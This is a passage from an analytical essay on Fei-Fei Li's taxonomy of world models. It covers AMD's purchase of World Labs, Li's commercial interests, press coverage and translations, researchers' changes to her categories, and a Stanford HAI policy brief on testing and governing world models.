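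AMD Ventures first invested in World Labs in its Series B, an earlier funding round, and invested again in the latest round. In 2025 AMD and World Labs began working together to train and run World Labs' models on AMD's chips. Oreskovic reports that Li described AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as a great friend and an early investor.

AMD's stated reasons for the World Labs deal have more to do with designing chips than with selling simulators. *AMD agrees to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2bn in stock* (Dina, 2026) reports that AMD expects the team to show it how AI workloads are changing and to help shape its future products. Li gave a similar explanation, writing that without "a focused hardware effort", AI is "hobbled in efficiency".

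This could make sense for AMD even if Marble never earned much. AMD's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $13.4 billion, or about $53.5 billion a year at that rate. If the researchers helped it design chips that raised revenue by 1%, AMD would bring in another $535 million a year, though only part of that would be profit.

The price could also make sense even if AMD thought World Labs would probably fail. Suppose AMD saw a 10% chance that World Labs would add $100 billion to AMD's value and a 90% chance that it would add nothing. The expected gain would be $10 billion, which is more than the price. AMD hasn't published its reasoning, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a valuation of $8.2 billion doesn't mean the buyer thinks success is likely, let alone that Li is right about simulators. By September World Labs was also more than a simulator company, since its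 newest model, Atlas, was at least as much a renderer.

NVIDIA presumably received shares in AMD, its rival in AI chips, through the sale, unless it had already sold its stake in World Labs or agreed other terms.

### Li's commercial interest

Li published the essay between the February funding and the September sale. As a co-founder, she presumably owned a large share of World Labs and would gain if its value rose. A widely read argument that simulators were the most important kind of world model could help raise that value. NVIDIA had a stake in the trillion-dollar claim both as the seller of Omniverse and as an investor in World Labs.

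Li was open about the first of these interests, presenting Marble as World Labs' own product. She attributes the trillion-dollar figure to NVIDIA instead of adopting it herself, but she doesn't mention that NVIDIA was an investor in World Labs, though the company had named it publicly less than four months earlier. A few words would have been enough, like those Radical Ventures included when it republished part of the essay and told readers that World Labs was one of its portfolio companies. Li's July discussion of robotics involved another investor. Her interviewer, Martin Casado, is a partner at a16z and backed World Labs early on.

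Li was selling a simulator when she ranked simulators first, but it would be unfair to assume that this explains the ranking. She may equally have founded the company because she already believed in the idea. People who think a technology is important often go to work on it, and they often know more about it than neutral observers do, so nobody could study this field seriously while ignoring everyone with a stake in it. LeCun also has a stake. He argues against generated pixels and explicit simulators while chairing a company that builds the alternative.

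Several of the essay's mistakes and omissions favour World Labs. The trillion-dollar figure is probably far too large for Omniverse alone. Li says that renderers cannot be trusted to train a robot, but she leaves out Ctrl-World, which had come out the year before and counts against her claim. She also compares an ideal simulator with today's renderers.

But Li also includes much that a sales pitch would leave out. She calls renderers "by far the most commercially mature" of the three, which directs anyone looking for revenue now to a different category. She warns of faults in generated geometry that could affect Marble's customers. She also classes World Labs' own RTFM as a renderer, although she could have blurred the definition to put it in the better category.

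The market figure matters little to Li's technical argument, because the size of the simulation market doesn't determine whether robots learn better from simulators or from video. The figure matters more to investors, who would do better to start with the $150 billion that NVIDIA attributes to Omniverse in its breakdown and then ask how much of that customers are already spending.

Li's incentives have changed since the sale. Her new employer, AMD, makes chips that can train and run renderers, simulators and planners, so it can profit whichever turns out to matter most. If she still ranks simulators first in a few years, it will be harder to attribute that to her commercial interests.

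## How the essay was received and used

Journalists noticed Li's commercial interest at once. DeepTech's *李飞飞最新长文* (2026), a Chinese translation with a short introduction, went up at 10:17 on 4 June, Beijing time. It called the essay "of course also World Labs' product manifesto". DeepTech left open whether Li's unified model would ever work, but thought her three categories might clear away some of the noise around world models.

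At least three more complete Chinese translations had appeared by 16:43 that day. Early coverage was mostly approving, but outlets interpreted the essay's purpose differently.

### Press coverage

| Outlet | Date | Main emphasis | Li's ranking of simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTech | 4 June | A confused term | Reported |
| 智东西 | 4 June | An abused term | Reported |
| TMTPost | 4 June | Where to invest | Reported as an opportunity |
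| The Paper | 5 June | Simulators as the shared foundation | Reported, in softer words |
| Associated Press | 24 June | A confused term and investors' interest | Left out |

In the headline of *李飞飞看不下去了！亲自下场“辟谣”世界模型* (2026), 智东西 claims that Li has lost patience and stepped in to "refute rumours" about world models, but the essay doesn't discuss any rumours. Li accepts that researchers in vision, robotics and generative AI are all building world models of some kind, and tries to distinguish between the kinds. The article itself is more careful and gives a fair eight-point summary before the translation.

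The Paper's *李飞飞长文拆解世界模型实现路径* (2026), which a science news site reposted on 5 June, states one of Li's claims more strongly than she does and another more weakly. Li says that renderers have no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure. The Paper says they don't grasp it at all, which the probing studies of video models contradict. Li also says that a model that has mastered only rendering or only planning "cannot do either" of the simulator's two jobs. The Paper says only that it may not be able to, which is easier to defend. The Paper also repeats the trillion-dollar figure for Omniverse without mentioning that it is NVIDIA's own estimate, and presents the whole text as Li's, "slightly abridged".

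The translations differ on a sentence near the end of the essay about the size of the three industries. DeepTech says each industry is worth billions of dollars, while The Paper puts them at around ten billion. 智东西 writes "hundred-billion-scale" without giving a currency, which would be about $14 billion if it means yuan.

The Associated Press introduced the essay to a general English-speaking audience three weeks later. Its article summarised the three categories but left out Li's view that simulators matter most, and ended on her line about planners: "A robot that can plan is a robot that can work." A reader who knew only this article would probably think she ranked planners first. The article also quoted Steve Jang, an investor at Kindred Ventures, who doesn't expect "one large, dense model to rule them all". His forecast is the opposite of Li's, though he wasn't replying to her and his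 firm backs several specialised companies.

### How far it spread

Li's Substack post had 37 likes in a copy captured on 3 June. In a second copy, from 4 June, it had 399 likes, 46 comments and 89 restacks (reposts to a reader's own followers). Both copies came from links on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. At that stage, each link had no comments and only the one point that submissions start with, so nobody else had voted for either.

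These numbers are small for an essay that TMTPost said was flooding screens, but they exclude people who read it in translation or on other sites. World Labs' next model, Atlas, got much more discussion on Hacker News in September, perhaps because programmers find more to argue about in a demonstration than in a classification.

### Feedback and drift

Readers who commented on a16z's excerpt liked how Li tied the term "world model" to the loop of action, state and observation. One wrote that the term had become "a Rorschach test", in which each group of researchers saw its own work.

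Another reader praised the taxonomy but disagreed with Li about what matters most. The reader argued that a robot depends above all on constant feedback about whether its last action worked, and gave the example of a humanoid that spills food in a restaurant kitchen and has to decide whether to keep cooking or clean up. The reader suggested using a team of specialised robots instead of one unified model.

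The point about feedback is sound, since a robot still has to look again however good its simulator is. But the feedback comes from the world through the robot's sensors, so it complements all three of Li's categories rather than competing with simulators for first place. The objection about the spill is weaker, because a cook and a cleaner would still need a rule for when the cook stops and calls the cleaner, and a single robot could follow the same rule.

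A third reader asked what would check whether a model was slowly drifting from reality. Rajat Ghosh, an independent researcher, raised the same problem in *Reduced-Order Models* and proposed a test for models that control systems such as power networks or data centre cooling. The model must either predict the result of every action it proposes within a guaranteed margin or indicate that it can't. A model with modest abilities could pass this test, but a usually excellent one would fail if it were sometimes confidently wrong.

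Ghosh finds an early version of such a check in face recognition. Turk and Pentland's 1991 program represented each picture as a mixture of typical faces, then redrew the picture from that mixture. If the result differed too much from the original, the program classified the picture as not a face.

A robot could check a simulator in a similar way. If the simulator keeps predicting that a cup will slide 11 centimetres and the camera keeps showing 8, the friction setting is probably wrong. But this check comes too late to prevent the first bad push. Ghosh would prefer an error limit that engineers can calculate in advance. Some older engineering models had one, but it held only seconds ahead, and engineers had to recalibrate it for each installation.

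### Whether a robot needs the whole scene

The best technical criticism came from a robotics PhD researcher's June 2026 blog essay, *What Should a Robot Dream About?* The researcher calls Li's categories "correct and underused" but rejects her emphasis on simulators for controlling robots, arguing that a robot needs "a predictor at the resolution of decisions", one detailed enough to tell a good action from a bad one, rather than an accurate model of everything in the room. To push a cup, the robot has to know about the cup, the table and the friction, but not the exact shape of the bookcase behind them.

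The argument rests partly on the cost of planning. The number of times a planner has to run its model before each movement is

candidates × steps ahead × rounds of search × passes per prediction

Testing 500 candidate plans of five steps each over four rounds, with one pass per prediction, takes 10,000 runs, about the number the blog gives for one current method. A diffusion model that needs 50 passes per prediction would take 500,000. If each run took a tenth of a millisecond and the robot did them one after another, it would wait one second in the first case and 50 seconds in the second.

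This is a strong argument against planning with full video, but a weaker one against Li's simulators. A physics engine needs little computation to simulate a rigid cup's motion once it has the cup's position. Estimating the position, mass and friction of everything from camera images takes much more, and the blog is right that a robot should do this only for the things that affect its decision.

The same blogger also describes a weakness in the abstract models they prefer. Many of these models learn by reducing the squared error of a single prediction, which teaches them to predict the average outcome. If a nudged cup rolls ten centimetres left half the time and ten centimetres right the other half, the best single prediction by that measure is that it stays where it is, which never happens. Engineers can avoid this with a physics engine by running it several times under slightly different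 conditions. The blogger also suspects that models trained on appearance miss important information about contact and force, which is where explicit simulators have their clearest advantage. The blogger writes that Li and her critic "can be right about different artifacts", since an architect does need the bookcase.

### Ramaswamy on who decides

Venkat Ramaswamy, who writes a newsletter on how people and AI work together, praised Li's "remarkably clear taxonomy" in *COIN #213. Beyond World Models* but said it leaves out governance. Drawing on readers' comments, Ramaswamy argued that a world model can predict that a door will open but can't determine whether the robot has permission to open it, or who is responsible if something goes wrong afterwards.

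Engineers can build part of this into a planner by giving a robot a list of doors it must not open, or by heavily penalizing plans that open them. But someone still has to write the list and take responsibility for it, and better prediction won't determine who that should be. Li's essay doesn't claim otherwise, so Ramaswamy has identified a limit of world models more than a mistake in the essay.

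Ramaswamy's remedy is a record of who approved an action, what it changed and what people learned from it. He calls this a "Tokenized Dynamic Intelligence", though it sounds like a detailed log. He doesn't explain how it would work in a hospital, for example, or who could demand to see it.

### How researchers changed the categories

Researchers took up Li's three names quickly but often changed what they meant. A team at Shanghai AI Laboratory called her scheme the most influential recent attempt to sort out the term "world model", but its paper, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, defines a planner as a model that "evaluates counterfactual futures", meaning it compares what different actions would lead to. Li requires only that a planner output actions. The narrower definition answers the objection that some of her planners predict nothing, but only by excluding plain vision-language-action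 models, which she includes. The team also defines a simulator by its ability to predict change, so a static scene doesn't qualify without a physics engine.

*Einstein World Models* (2026) made a bigger change. It describes a language model that reasons with the help of visual thought experiments, for which it calls on a separate "world-module". Renderers are the default module. Simulators are for cases where the language model needs to step in and change something, and the paper says its central mechanism doesn't require them. Planning stays with the language model. For this purpose, Li's most consequential category has become optional. (The paper cites the essay as "Li and Labs, 2026", as though World Labs were a second author with the surname Labs.)

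By October, the survey *Physical AI* had a two-axis chart like the Shanghai team's. It treats the ways of representing a world as parts that engineers can combine. For example, a diffusion model might work on pixels or on a list of objects, and either version could feed a robot's policy.

The most surprising change in how Marble was classified came in a policy brief that Li co-wrote. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) gives Marble as an example of a renderer, less than eight weeks after Li's essay presented it as World Labs' first move into simulation. The table compares how five texts classify Marble and Google's Genie models.

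| Text | What makes a model a simulator | Genie | Marble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's essay | It outputs state | Renderer | First step into simulation |
| *Einstein World Models* | A user can intervene and see what follows | Simulator | Not placed |
| Shanghai team | It predicts how states change after an action | Outputs frames but goes beyond passive rendering | Between renderer and simulator |
| Zhang and colleagues | It models geometry, physics and change | Not placed | Renderer |
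| TMTPost in October | It predicts what an action will change | Between renderer and simulator | Renderer |

Much of the disagreement is over whether a simulator must provide measurable geometry, as Marble does, or respond to actions, as Genie does. The meaning of a claim about "simulators" in this literature therefore depends on which definition the author used.

### From functions to levels

TMTPost's article of 4 October went further and turned the categories into three levels. It put Marble on the lowest, Waymo's and Wayve's driving models on the second, and sent Yann LeCun's AMI Labs "straight to the third". The article came from the same contributor account as the June reprint and is also labelled as AI-generated. In June, the account had recommended simulators as the great opportunity. In October, it put planners at the top, claiming that choosing the next action was the original academic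 meaning of "world model", although the older papers didn't use the term that way.

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* arranges its levels as a ladder, with each level including the ones below it. Li's functions don't build on one another that way. For example, a vision-language-action model can choose a movement without drawing or simulating anything, and a physics engine doesn't need to choose anything to simulate a factory.

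Li herself has encouraged reading the three categories as a ladder, though. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), an August interview, she said that a simulator "goes deeper" than a renderer and a planner "goes furthest". She was explaining why the three need different rules, and the ranking makes sense as a scale of risk, because a planner's mistake can make a vehicle hit someone. TMTPost used its levels to judge products and companies, and complained that investors price first-level products on the hope of third-level capabilities. That complaint may be fair, but one can make it without ranking the categories.

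Datawhale's *What Is a World Model*, part of an open Chinese course, teaches Li's ranking with a smaller change. It says that simulators get the least commercial attention, whereas Li wrote that they get the least public attention and cited Omniverse to show how much commercial interest they attracted.

### The Stanford policy brief

Stanford HAI published the brief on 27 July 2026. Its nine authors include Li, the institute's executive director Russell Wald and the national security scholar Amy Zegart. By their definition, a world model has to keep a "working representation" of its surroundings and use it to forecast changes, above all those that follow from an action. This definition is stricter than Li's usage in June. A text-to-video model that keeps no lasting record of a scene and takes no actions would not meet it, yet the brief includes renderers as one of its three kinds of world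 model.

The brief also treats simulators as less essential than Li's essay did. Zhang and colleagues write that explicit simulation may be an important route to physical accuracy but isn't the only one, because some world action models learn to plan directly from video. Li's essay had called such models a promising concept but still described simulation as the bridge. Because her name is on the brief, this is the closest thing to a published concession on that point.

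Its main concern is that people will use a world model in place of the real world without checking that the two match. Its example is a self-driving car that trains in a simulation that understates the risk of skidding in rain, then takes its safety test in the same simulation. The formula for how far a pushed cup slides also gives a car's braking distance. At 50 kilometres an hour, that is 14 metres if the coefficient of friction is 0.7, and nearly 25 if it is 0.4. A car that learned to leave 15 metres would pass any number of tests in a simulation set to 0.7, but would hit the car in front on a road where the true value was 0.4.

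According to the brief, no existing benchmark is good enough to justify approving a world model for safety-critical use. Li added in the August interview that leading models now get nearly perfect scores on some simulated tasks but remain unreliable in the real world. Stanford HAI quotes her as saying that "rigorous field testing" must therefore continue for now.

#### Data and military use

According to the brief, the scarcest resource will be recordings that pair what a machine sensed with what it did, such as the logs of robots and vehicle fleets. Nobody can collect these from the web, so a company has to run machines in the real world. Each machine it sells brings in more data, so the companies that are ahead may stay ahead. In the August interview, Li said this risk concerned her most. When a government buys a driverless shuttle, the manufacturer may also own the only detailed simulator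 of it, which would leave the manufacturer judging its own product.

Later events suggest that computing power may also concentrate the industry. TMTPost observed in October that nearly all the leading world-model companies now had ties to a computing giant. NVIDIA had invested in several, Amazon had signed up Decart and Odyssey as cloud customers, and AMD was buying Li's company two months after the brief came out.

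On military use, Zegart is concerned that cheap simulation could help weaker states and armed groups test weapons and tactics without much combat experience. A system that guides aid through a disaster zone could also guide a weapon. The authors warn that a simulated exercise may make an army look readier than it is, and that two sides with fast autonomous systems could misread each other in a crisis. They argue mostly from what such systems could do, which is reasonable for an early technology but leaves the size of the danger uncertain. They also call early American leadership an urgent priority, which is in tension with their warnings about haste, although they say that speed without reliable systems creates weaknesses too.

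#### Recommendations

The authors think a rigid set of rules would be premature. Their main proposals for the United States are:

- The National Science Foundation should coordinate shared robot data and public-interest simulations, so that universities and small companies can use them.
- The standards agency NIST should develop ways to test world models, while the agency for each sector defines the conditions that matter there.
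- People independent of the developer should carry out the tests and also choose the test conditions.
- Developers should delete raw sensor data they no longer need once they have validated a simulator.
- Robots and vehicles should keep a time-stamped record of what they sensed, what they inferred and what they did.
- Government buyers should be able to inspect a supplier's simulator and should also test the product in the real world.

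The time-stamped record covers much of what Ramaswamy wanted and is far more concrete. If a hospital robot blocked an emergency exit, investigators could find out whether it had failed to see the door, mistaken it for a wall, or recognised it and stopped there anyway.

The brief uses Li's categories to explain the technology but advises against writing them into law. It says thresholds for each category would be "easily gamed or outgrown", so safeguards should depend on how people use a system. For example, a rule requiring physical accuracy only from simulators would not have covered Ctrl-World, the renderer that Guo and colleagues used to train a robot.

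The paper discloses that Stanford HAI has received money from NVIDIA and Google, and that Li was running World Labs while on partial leave from the university. Some of the proposals could have helped her company, which had no large fleet of robots. Publicly funded robot data would have narrowed its gap with competitors that had one. But it would also have helped any university laboratory, and stricter outside testing would have applied to World Labs' simulations too.
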